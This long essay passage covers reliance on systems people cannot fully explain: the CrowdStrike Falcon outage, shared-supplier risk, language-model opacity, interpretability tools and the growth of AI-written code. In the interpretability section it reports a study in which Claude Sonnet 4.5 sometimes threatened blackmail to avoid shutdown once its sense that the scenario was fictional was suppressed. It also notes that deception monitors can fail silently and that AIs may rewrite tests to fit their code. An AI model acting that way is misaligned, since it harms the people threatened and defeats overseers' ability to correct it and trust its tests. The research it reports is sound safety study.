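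CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small files of detection rules to all customers at once. Falcon includes AI models, but the faulty file was separate from them.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule that the company added in February 2024. The rule type could compare 21 values with a pattern, but the code that collected the values supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the 12 automated test cases and the first rules sent to customers, in March and April, all had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value.

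On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules for its Falcon software, one of which required a specific value in the 21st place of a list. A checking program approved that rule because it assumed the list would have 21 values. On customers' computers the list had only 20, so Falcon read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. A one-line check that the list was long enough would have prevented the crash.

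The wildcard resembles the impurity in Fogbank. In both cases, a gap in understanding did no harm while the inputs stayed the same, and repeated success made people overconfident. CrowdStrike said it released the new rules partly because the earlier ones had worked.

According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. This protected computers that had been switched off, but many that already had the file crashed each time they started, often before they could download the replacement. Someone had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some organisations couldn't access their keys because of the outage.

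Microsoft released a tool to speed this up. According to Microsoft's *KB5042429*, a technician puts a USB stick into the affected machine, restarts it, presses a key to open the start-up menu, and types in the recovery key if prompted. Where USB sticks wouldn't work, technicians could start machines over a local network. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online was about 99 per cent of the usual figure, within normal weekly variation.

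CrowdStrike published its full analysis on 6 August, 18 days after the failure. The company was investigating itself and faced possible legal claims, so it had reason to present the fault as an unlikely combination of errors. But the analysis is specific enough for outsiders to verify, and in it CrowdStrike admits to a missing check, inadequate tests and the lack of a staged release.

### When many organisations share a supplier

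Several small faults had to coincide within CrowdStrike, much as Perrow describes. Outside the company, the failure was simple, because the same file reached millions of machines and affected each in the same way. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. It explained that the effects were still wide because many enterprises that run critical services used CrowdStrike. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air, and interruptions to banking and healthcare.

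Hospitals that share a software supplier are more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose ten hospitals use ten different security programs, each of which fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hospitals are down on a given day is 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten use the same program, the chance is 0.001, so it happens about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when all the hospitals fail together, none of them can take the others' patients.

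The shared program might well be better, since a large supplier can afford better engineers. If it failed on only one day in ten thousand, the hospitals would have a tenth as many failures in total, and each would be right to buy it. But about once every 27 years, it would fail at all of them on the same day. No single hospital has much reason to pay for a worse program to make the others safer, so customers who each choose sensibly can end up with more shared risk than they would choose as a group.

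Staged releases reduce this risk without giving up the shared supplier. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a small group of machines first, those machines would have crashed and the company could have stopped the release. It has since adopted this practice and lets customers decide when they receive new rules. In Perrow's terms, the delay loosens the coupling. But a rule against a new kind of attack also reaches most customers later.

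### The five questions

Engineers understood the parts of both systems, or could have if they had looked. At CrowdStrike, a developer who compared the two numbers, 20 and 21, would have seen the mismatch. The Iberian grid was less well understood, because operators couldn't see what rooftop solar panels were doing and hadn't checked many of the protection settings. In both cases understanding was distributed, with gaps. This supports the extension view to the extent that people had already built, without AI, systems that could surprise their own operators.

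Investigators were able to explain both failures. The blackout panel could also work out what would have happened under different conditions, which regulators investigating the flash crash could not do with confidence, because electrical engineers have reliable equations for a grid and there are none for traders. The panel's main obstacle was access to data, and it recommended a permanent arrangement for sharing it. If AI controlled part of a grid, investigators would also need to simulate its decisions. They could run a stored copy of the model on the recorded inputs, if the operator had kept both. This would reproduce the model's decisions but might not explain them.

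The cascade took only 27 seconds to go from the Granada transformer to the last link with France, too fast for anyone to take over. Afterwards, people restarted power stations and, in the CrowdStrike outage, went from computer to computer with a USB stick. Their success depended on having tools that didn't rely on the failed system. The lost recovery keys and dead phones show how easily organisations overlook this, and a repair crew that relied on a remotely hosted AI model for instructions would have the same weakness. The panel recommended 24 hours of backup communications for grid operators and important power stations, and realistic black-start tests every three years.

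The need for people is harder to reconcile with the intensification view. Operators in Spain switched the reactors manually, which was one of the weaknesses there, and the panel wants automatic controls instead. This seems right, since a person can't respond usefully to a voltage that is rising by the second. But restoring power required judgement for more than twelve hours, especially after the planned black starts failed. Operators will get less practice once they no longer do the routine switching, so automation makes the joint exercises that the panel also recommended more important. If an AI managed the restoration too, those operators wouldn't be needed in ordinary years, and there might be nobody able to cope when the AI failed.

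When Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of the European grid, automatic devices cut the lines to France. The rest of Europe was unaffected apart from a brief disturbance near the border, and France could then help Spain restart. CrowdStrike's customers had no such boundary between them, although their Mac and Linux machines kept working. If a developer updated a widely used AI model for every customer on the same day, a fault could reach them all, as CrowdStrike's did. Staged releases would help with faults that show up within minutes, such as crashes, but a model that had become slightly worse at judging insurance claims could pass through every stage before anyone noticed.

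## AI models whose developers cannot fully explain them

CrowdStrike could trace the crash of 8.5 million computers to one missing value because programmers had written the code that tried to read it. When a language model gives a wrong answer, its developers usually can't trace the error to a line of code. They wrote the program that trained the model, but the training produced the numerical values that determine its answers.

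### How training produces opacity

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Developers choose the layout of the calculation, called the architecture, but not the weights, which number in the billions in a large model. They also choose the data, mostly a huge amount of text, and the objective, which measures how wrong the model's guesses are.

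The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. The training program gives the model a passage, compares its guess with the token that really came next, and works out whether raising each weight slightly would have made the guess better or worse. Then it moves every weight a tiny step in the better direction. If w stands for all the weights together and L(w) for the error, each step is

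w(new) = w(old) − η × ∇L(w(old)),

where ∇L is a list of slopes, one per weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The error for one token is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. After enough steps the model can continue a text fluently, and more training of a similar kind turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

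Suppose a model's training text often mentions that Austin is the capital of Texas. The model learns this through many small corrections to its weights, which make "Austin" likely in the right places, without anyone entering the fact directly. The same weights are also used for thousands of other facts. This makes the fact harder to trace than a rule in ordinary software. A programmer who finds an odd seven-day delay in an old benefits program can at least point to the line responsible, even if she can't say why it is there.

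A developer can read every weight in a model, but a weight means nothing by itself, and neither do most neurons, the units whose outputs pass from layer to layer. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers at Anthropic found a few neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, while the great majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many of them, which researchers call superposition. The training objective does not discourage this, because it scores only the model's guesses, not how clearly its internal workings are organised.

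### Three things people may not understand

People who say that nobody understands AI may mean the training procedure, the internal computation, or the behaviour in new situations. Engineers understand the training procedure well enough to write, repeat and improve it, although the theory of why it works so well is incomplete. The internal computation is how a particular model gets from a question to an answer, and most of it is unknown. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the difference by saying that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

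People can often predict or check a model's behaviour without knowing anything about its computation. A programmer can run code that a model wrote, and a mathematician can check its proof. But tests are mainly evidence about cases that resemble the tests. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, gives the example of Inception, a network that Google built to recognise images. Its engineers knew how they had built it, and it sorted ordinary photographs very well, but its record on those photographs did not reveal how it could be fooled. MIT undergraduates changed a picture of a cat in ways that a person would not notice, and the network classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also made a plastic turtle that the network classified as a rifle from every angle.

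### Is this ignorance unprecedented?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers' lack of understanding of their AI models was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". In ordinary software, he wrote, a video game character speaks a line because somebody programmed it to, whereas AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions for that growth but can't say exactly what will result. Amodei has a financial interest in the subject, because his company sells such models and hopes to profit from being able to explain them. But the claim doesn't make his product look good, and Barez and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, also start from the premise that these models are not well understood.

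The claim is historically too strong. The mechanism of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is unknown according to the leaflet Zittrain quotes. Drug companies have long worked by trial and error, testing new substances on mice and then on people, and keeping what helps. Zittrain dates the discovery of aspirin to 1897 and the explanation of how it works to 1995. The pharmacologist John Vane had found much of the explanation by 1971, which was still more than seventy years after the discovery. Amodei partly concedes the point in a footnote that lists economies and the development of the human brain among the things people understand in principle but not in detail.

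Drugs are easier to trust without an explanation than language models are, because each drug has a narrower range of uses. Its label gives a condition and a dose, and a trial can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. A language model may draft a will and reorder a factory's stock on the same day. Its developer may also replace it within months, while a drug's molecule stays the same, but this difference is a less convincing reason to trust drugs more, since a stored model is just as fixed. Testers can run that model a million times without hurting anyone, but they can't list the situations it will meet.

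People also rely on one another without being able to read each other's brains. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. But a passenger can trust a pilot because the pilot also wants to survive the flight, she can lose her licence or go to prison, and people have thousands of years of experience of how other people behave. That experience helps people infer one ability from another. Someone who can land in fog can surely land in sunshine, whereas a model may solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. A court can fine the company that made the model, but it has no obvious way to deter the model itself.

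AI models are easier to study than pilots in one respect. Researchers can copy a model, rerun a decision it made, change one thing inside it and observe the result, which they can't do with a pilot.

A narrower version of Amodei's claim holds up against these objections. People have often used products they couldn't explain, and have always depended on minds they couldn't inspect. But AI models are the first manufactured products to do such a wide range of mental work when people have neither an engineering explanation of how they work nor the usual reasons for trusting a person.

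### Intellectual debt

Zittrain, who studies law and technology, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they obtain answers first and leave the explanations for later. He doesn't think this is always a mistake. In his view, it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown, and nobody needs a theory of why a computer's pizza recipe tastes good. But he worries about what happens as unexplained answers accumulate.

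An organisation might start using a model to screen medical images because the model is usually right, then stop employing the people who used to do the screening, leaving no human answers to compare with the model's. Other programs begin to use the model's output as data. The population of patients changes, the training data goes out of date, and the staff forget that the model is there. Each step may be sensible, but eventually a wrong answer could come from any of several models, and nobody has a list of them. Zittrain also fears that fewer people will look for explanations, because companies own much of the data and may be content with answers that work.

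Testing can quickly fall behind the number of possible interactions, as it does with drugs. Two drugs that are each safe may be dangerous together. Ten drugs can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while 20 drugs can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. No regulator could test them all, so doctors discover many bad interactions after the drugs are on sale. Few patients take 20 drugs, and a doctor or pharmacist can review the prescriptions of those who do. But programs that set prices or answer each other's messages can interact without anyone having decided to combine them.

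Zittrain's best example involves two booksellers and no AI at all. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new offer from two sellers on Amazon for an ordinary book about flies was over $1.7 million. He watched the prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them. Seller A set its price just below Seller B's, presumably to be the cheapest. Seller B set its price well above A's, presumably because it didn't have the book and planned to buy A's copy if a customer turned up. Each day, in effect,

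A = 0.9983 × B, and then B = 1.27059 × A.

One full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $1.7 million in about 41 rounds. Either rule would have settled at once on a reasonable price against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they had to raise prices because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1.

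Both rules were simple, so being able to explain each system doesn't necessarily prevent trouble when they interact. The flash crash had already shown this on a larger scale. But the rules' simplicity made the problem easy to diagnose. If the sellers had used trained models that weighed hundreds of inputs, Eisen would still have seen the prices climb, but he probably could not have worked out why with a few days of arithmetic.

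The word "debt" may be too optimistic, since it implies that someone could repay it. The explanation of how aspirin works turned out to be short enough for a textbook, but there may be no comparably short explanation of a large model. Zittrain's practical proposal doesn't require one. He wants a kind of balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained answers, and he suggests that companies deposit widely used algorithms and data where academics can study them. Researchers would then at least know where explanations were most urgently needed.

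### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Much of their work involves looking for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person would recognise. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic found at most about 3 per cent of the medium-sized model's features.

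In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how features combine to produce an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using parts that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened which others, removed the weak connections and grouped the remaining features by meaning. The resulting diagram showed how the imitation reached its answer. To test whether the original model worked the same way, they suppressed the corresponding features in it and checked whether its output changed as they expected from the diagram.

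Anthropic traced the steps a model uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the total while another works out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 is 15. If the estimate narrows the total to somewhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Nobody taught the model this method. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as a schoolchild would. It probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to add separately, through training to get sums right. An official who asks a model why it rejected a claim could likewise get a sensible explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its decision.

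Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from these successes. Even in these examples, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic, analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human effort.

A newer method is much quicker to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. At each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer updates. The researchers calculated how a small change to h at layer ℓ would alter the same kind of list at the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

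J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all positions t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying h by J(ℓ) estimates what that layer's activity would contribute to the final layer. The model already converts its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the researchers could apply the same conversion to this estimate and read off the highest-scoring tokens. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

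Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A tool for reading the model's internal activity showed "spider" partway through the calculation, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which showed that the pattern helped produce the answer. Patterns of this kind make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently but almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps.

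The finding that matters most for dependence makes good behaviour in a safety test weaker evidence about behaviour outside one. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Unmodified, it never attempted blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers switched off patterns like these, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Switching them off may have disturbed other things too, so this doesn't establish what the model would do to a real executive.

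Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assessed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on a model from another company. He expects the lens to help suggest what might be wrong with a model, but he also expects many false alarms and doesn't think it will catch everything important. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens is imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

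In a November 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues write that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do, and that the most detailed methods require too much computation to use on the largest models. The tools can also fail without warning. If a monitor watches for a feature linked to deception, and that feature stops tracking deception on a new kind of input, the monitor gives no sign that it has stopped working. Researchers who report no sign of deception may therefore have only looked in the wrong place. *Position* (2026) identifies a related weakness in swapping experiments, based on a small audit of papers. These experiments can show that a pattern affects a model's answer without showing that the model has no other way to reach it.

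Even very small networks have been hard to explain conclusively. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained to do a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained in 2023 how they worked, a second argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third found in 2025 that both were incomplete. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Interpretability has progressed since 2025, but the review's findings suggest that date is optimistic. According to the review, the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is also largely untested.

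### The five questions

Engineers understand the chips, the training code and the layout of the network, but nobody understands large parts of the computation that the trained model performs. Fogbank also had a part that nobody understood, and it mattered, while Read's pencil had none. How much this supports the intensification view depends on what the model replaces. If it replaces written rules, it removes an explanation that used to exist. If it replaces a claims examiner, the difference is smaller, because nobody could inspect the workings of her brain either, and Dehaene and colleagues point out that people also invent explanations for their own thinking. Still, her colleagues have a lifetime's experience of judging when a person's reasons are genuine.

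Nobody has understood these models before, so researchers are discovering how they work for the first time rather than recovering lost knowledge. In some ways they are better placed than the Fogbank engineers, because they have a complete record of the weights and can run as many experiments as their resources allow. This gives the extension view some support. But outsiders can do this work only on models whose weights they can obtain. For many of the leading commercial models, they depend on what the developer chooses to study and publish.

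A model performs billions of operations for every word, so no person could take over its calculation. People can only do the task in their own way, if they are still in practice. Opacity also makes it hard to know when to step in. A failing pump makes a noise or trips an alarm, but a model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

A company needs electricity, computers and technicians to run a trained model, but it can run and sell the model without understanding how it works, so one of the usual pressures to explain a product is missing. Researchers are also using AI for part of the explaining. It already labels features and can carry out whole investigations, and this may be the only practical way to examine a billion features. People would then be in the position of Hardwig's layman twice over, because they would rely on one system they can't check to assess another.

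Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a doctored picture that fools one copy will fool them all. Ten offices of human examiners would make more varied mistakes, which supports the intensification view. Buying models from several developers reduces the risk of a shared fault, but it would not have helped the booksellers, whose separate systems went wrong only by reacting to each other. Simple limits can stop that kind of failure even if nobody understands the systems. A maximum price would have stopped the two systems from driving up the price of the book about flies, and a five-second pause in trading helped to steady the E-mini.

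## Software written mostly by AI

Language models write ordinary code, which people can understand by reading it, unlike the models' weights. A competent programmer could follow a billing system written by a model, for example. But models write much faster than people read, so a company can end up running programs that nobody on its staff understands, though they could with enough time to read them.

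### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's production software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

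The share of code written by AI depends heavily on which code is counted. Suppose an engineer writes 200 lines of a product by hand, while Claude writes 800 lines for the product and 2,000 lines of scripts that she runs once and deletes. Claude has written 80 per cent of the merged code and 93 per cent of all the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists Google among the companies that say AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code, citing its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The paper doesn't define "new code" for Google, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Both companies are reporting on their own code, and both sell AI that writes code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim about Anthropic. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson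 gave Fortune (2026) a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Fortune also reported much lower shares elsewhere, including about 30 per cent at Microsoft in April 2025, though coding tools have improved a lot since then.

None of these figures measures how well people understand the code. An engineer may have planned and checked every line that Claude wrote, or may never have opened the file.

### Comprehension debt

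In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) argues that AI is widening the gap between the code organisations run and the code their people understand. Jason Gorman coined the term in 2025, according to thenote.app's *Comprehension debt*. Osmani is a software engineer, and the Romanian newspaper Monitorul de Galați says he works for Anthropic. If so, he is warning about a product his employer sells.

Osmani's argument starts with code review, in which a programmer reads a colleague's change before it goes into the program. Review was always slow, but it forced a second person to understand the change, and it spread knowledge through the team. It worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. With AI, the junior engineer can produce code faster than the senior one can check it. The code also looks tidy and passes its tests, which used to be fairly good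 signs that somebody had thought about it.

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in the code that make later work harder. Technical debt tends to be noticeable because builds slow down and people dread changing certain files, but comprehension debt can grow unnoticed until the team needs to change something. Osmani cites the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team that by its seventh week could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. Nobody on the team could explain the design decisions. By Naur's standard, the program had died within two months, even though the whole team was still together.

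Some invented numbers show how quickly the debt can build up. A team can carefully review 8,000 lines a week. It used to write 5,000, so it could read everything. With AI it produces 20,000. If W is the number of lines written each week, R the number reviewed and t the number of weeks, the unread stock is

D = (W − R) × t.

After a year of 50 working weeks, D is (20,000 − 8,000) × 50, or 600,000 lines. If the team then stopped writing, it would need 75 weeks to catch up.

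People also forget code and change jobs. If the team loses a fifth of its knowledge each year, it can never know more than about five years' worth of reading, which here is two million lines, because at that point it forgets as much each year as it learns. Many old COBOL systems outgrew this limit long ago. With AI, a system can outgrow it in a few years instead of a few decades.

The calculation treats all lines as equally important, which they aren't. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) lists kinds of software that people can reasonably use without reading the code, such as personal tools, prototypes and throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check. Mistakes in these usually do little harm. Ewerlöf contrasts these kinds of software with software for hospitals, banks and power plants. A team with 600,000 unread lines may be safe if most of them belong to prototypes, so it needs to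 know which lines it hasn't read as well as how many.

### The review bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that a programmer submits for review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

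The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller requests. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI, a factor of about 1.46 in their preferred estimate. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it set no limit on spending for AI tools.

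The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

For every 100 requests in early 2025 there were about 310 a year later, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65 even though the percentage fell. The number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. People were probably checking more changes than ever, but they were falling far behind. The developer who submitted an unreviewed change may have read it carefully, but the company's records don't show whether she did.

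The usual warning signs did not appear. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total. The merge rate drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss defects, outages and the difficulty of later changes. The merge rate is also a weaker measure of quality when reviewers are lenient or automatic, and a revert requires someone to notice a fault. The company had been producing large amounts of AI code for less than a year, and Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, argues from his experience as a programmer that hard-to-maintain code can take months or years to cause visible trouble.

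In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180 per cent more commits, which are small recorded changes to code. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but put out only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that people install.

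Their explanation is that code is useful only in combination with human work, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They model each stage of production with a standard formula for combining two inputs, and estimate that the inputs substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. If X is the code available and H the human effort, and the two count equally, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

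With X and H both at 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any weights, the work that people still have to do limits the gain from automating the rest.

Demirer and colleagues don't measure whether anyone understands the code either, and they can judge its quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads. But the bottleneck they identify consists partly of people reading and deciding, which is how people used to come to understand the code. A company that wants more releases therefore has a reason to remove people from review. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to do this late in the study period, letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

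Other evidence suggests that reviewers are under strain. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found that after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared, experienced contributors to open-source projects reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and produced 19 per cent less of their own. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by roughly half since early 2024. The decline was almost as large for code with no detectable AI involvement, perhaps because reviewers had less time for everyone's code or because much of the AI code went undetected.

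Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck. Its engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude now checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. That is useful, especially because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the checks would still have missed most of them.

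A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the writer. Suppose 1 per cent of AI-written changes contain a serious fault and the reviewer misses a tenth of these. If it is equally likely to miss any of the faults, one change in 1,000 is accepted with a serious fault. But if half the faults come from a misunderstanding that the writer and reviewer share, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so about one change in 180 is accepted with a serious fault.

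### Whether developers understand the code

A few experiments have tested understanding directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished the first task more accurately but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend the website without the agent, the agent users did not do much better than the others, although they had started from more accurate code. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so a manager looking only at their results could not have told the two groups apart.

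*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) compares how well developers understood code they had written with how well they understood code they had generated. They generally rated their understanding of the generated code lower, and the researchers also measured it as lower. The developers seem to have had a fair idea of where their understanding was weaker, unlike people in the studies of explanatory depth, who overrated theirs. Even so, ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described his method as "tests pass, zap, done".

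One participant blamed the code itself, saying he found human-written code easier to follow. His example was an unfamiliar program from the experiment that he had understood better than his own generated one, but AI had written that program too. This is only one person, but it suggests that the effort someone puts into reading matters more than who wrote the code. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) supports this with an analysis of 5,027 Python files written by three AI agents. Over 90 per cent of the constructs were basic, much as in human code. Simple constructs can still add up to a confusing program, but the constructs themselves are rarely the obstacle.

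A trial of programmers learning a new library with AI also found weaker understanding (see the section on colonoscopy below). The evidence supports Osmani's claim that people who generate code tend to understand it less. There is weaker evidence about how this affects a working company, because students extending a small website are doing a very different task from engineers repairing a payments system. A better test would take AI-written and hand-written code that a professional team merged in the same month, plant faults in both six months later, and compare how long the repairs take with and without AI.

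### The comparison with compilers

Trusting code that nobody reads has a good precedent. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. Compilers now do this, and hardly anyone looks at the output. On this argument, English is the new programming language, and reading AI-written code will soon seem as old-fashioned as reading machine instructions does now.

But source code leaves a compiler much less to decide. The definition of a programming language specifies what a program means, so if the source code adds 2 and 3 and the machine gets 6, the compiler is wrong. An instruction in English leaves far more open. "Refund customers whose parcels arrive late" doesn't specify whether a parcel is late after the promised hour or the promised day, what to do if only one of two parcels is late, or whether someone already refunded after complaining should get another refund. The model has to decide,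 and its decisions may appear only in the code. Osmani points out that two human engineers working from one specification would also write programs that behave differently in many ways, without either being wrong.

Compilers also have maintainers who understand them. When a compiler produces a bad instruction, they can usually find the line responsible and correct it for everyone. The chain of trust that Hardwig described therefore ends with someone who can explain what the compiler does. A popular compiler has also translated so many programs that somebody has probably already met most of the faults an ordinary user would. The refund program is new, so its first users will discover its faults.

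Language definitions have gaps and compilers have bugs, so the difference is one of degree, but it is a large one. Another common reply, that a compiler gives the same output every time while a model may not, seems less important. A developer could make a model perfectly repeatable, and the instruction about refunds would still be just as vague.

A human colleague is a better comparison for people who want to trust AI code. On a large project, most programmers never read most of the others' code. They rely on each author having understood her own part, and they can ask her about it later. People can be responsible for things they don't understand, though Ewerlöf argues otherwise. A hospital director is responsible for operations she could not perform, but she can name the surgeon who understands them. If nobody read the refund program, the company can't name anyone who understands it.

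### Tests, proofs and explanations

The company might still have other good reasons to trust the program, of which tests are the most familiar. They worked well for the Bun port, where about a million checks existed before the AI started. Osmani objects that people can't test for something that hasn't occurred to them. Nobody, he says, writes a test to make sure an item doesn't turn completely transparent when a user drags it. An AI may also rewrite hundreds of tests to fit its new code, and then passing them shows very little.

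Programmers can check their tests with mutation testing, in which a tool introduces small faults, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and counts how many the tests catch. Gabriela Moreira, who runs Quint and so has a stake in the subject, recommends this in TechRadar's *'Whatever you try to fix breaks things even more'*. She acknowledges that systems in which many things happen at once are especially hard to test, because events can occur in too many different orders.

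Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input. It comes closest to letting people rely on AI code as they rely on compiler output, because they can rely on the proof without reading the program. But people still have to get the specification right. If the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items that went in.

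A benefits system can't be specified in two lines the way sorting can. Osmani observes that a specification complete enough to settle everything would be more or less the program in another language. Moreira calls formal verification probably the strongest tool against attackers, but says it is still not feasible for all the code in a system. Formal verification therefore seems a good substitute for reading the code where the requirement is short and the program is long, as in encryption, and a poor one where most of the difficulty is in deciding what the program should do.

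AI could also explain the code it writes. Phoenix (2026), in *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, accepts that the gap exists but thinks Osmani has the wrong remedy, arguing that people don't have to keep an understanding of a program in their heads if a model can explain any part of it whenever they need it. Willison has tried having AI explain the changes between two versions of one of his projects. He also quotes a developer who asks for every plan in two forms, a technical one for the model and a readable essay for himself.

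In the earlier example, explanations that let the team review code three times as fast would raise its capacity from 8,000 to 24,000 lines a week, more than the 20,000 it produces, so the debt would stop growing. But the explanations would have to be right, and *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can struggle to understand code. A programmer can check an explanation of what code does by running the code, but this takes some of the time that the explanation saved. Phoenix's remedy also assumes that people will know when to ask, and someone who hasn't thought about second refunds won't ask how the program handles them.

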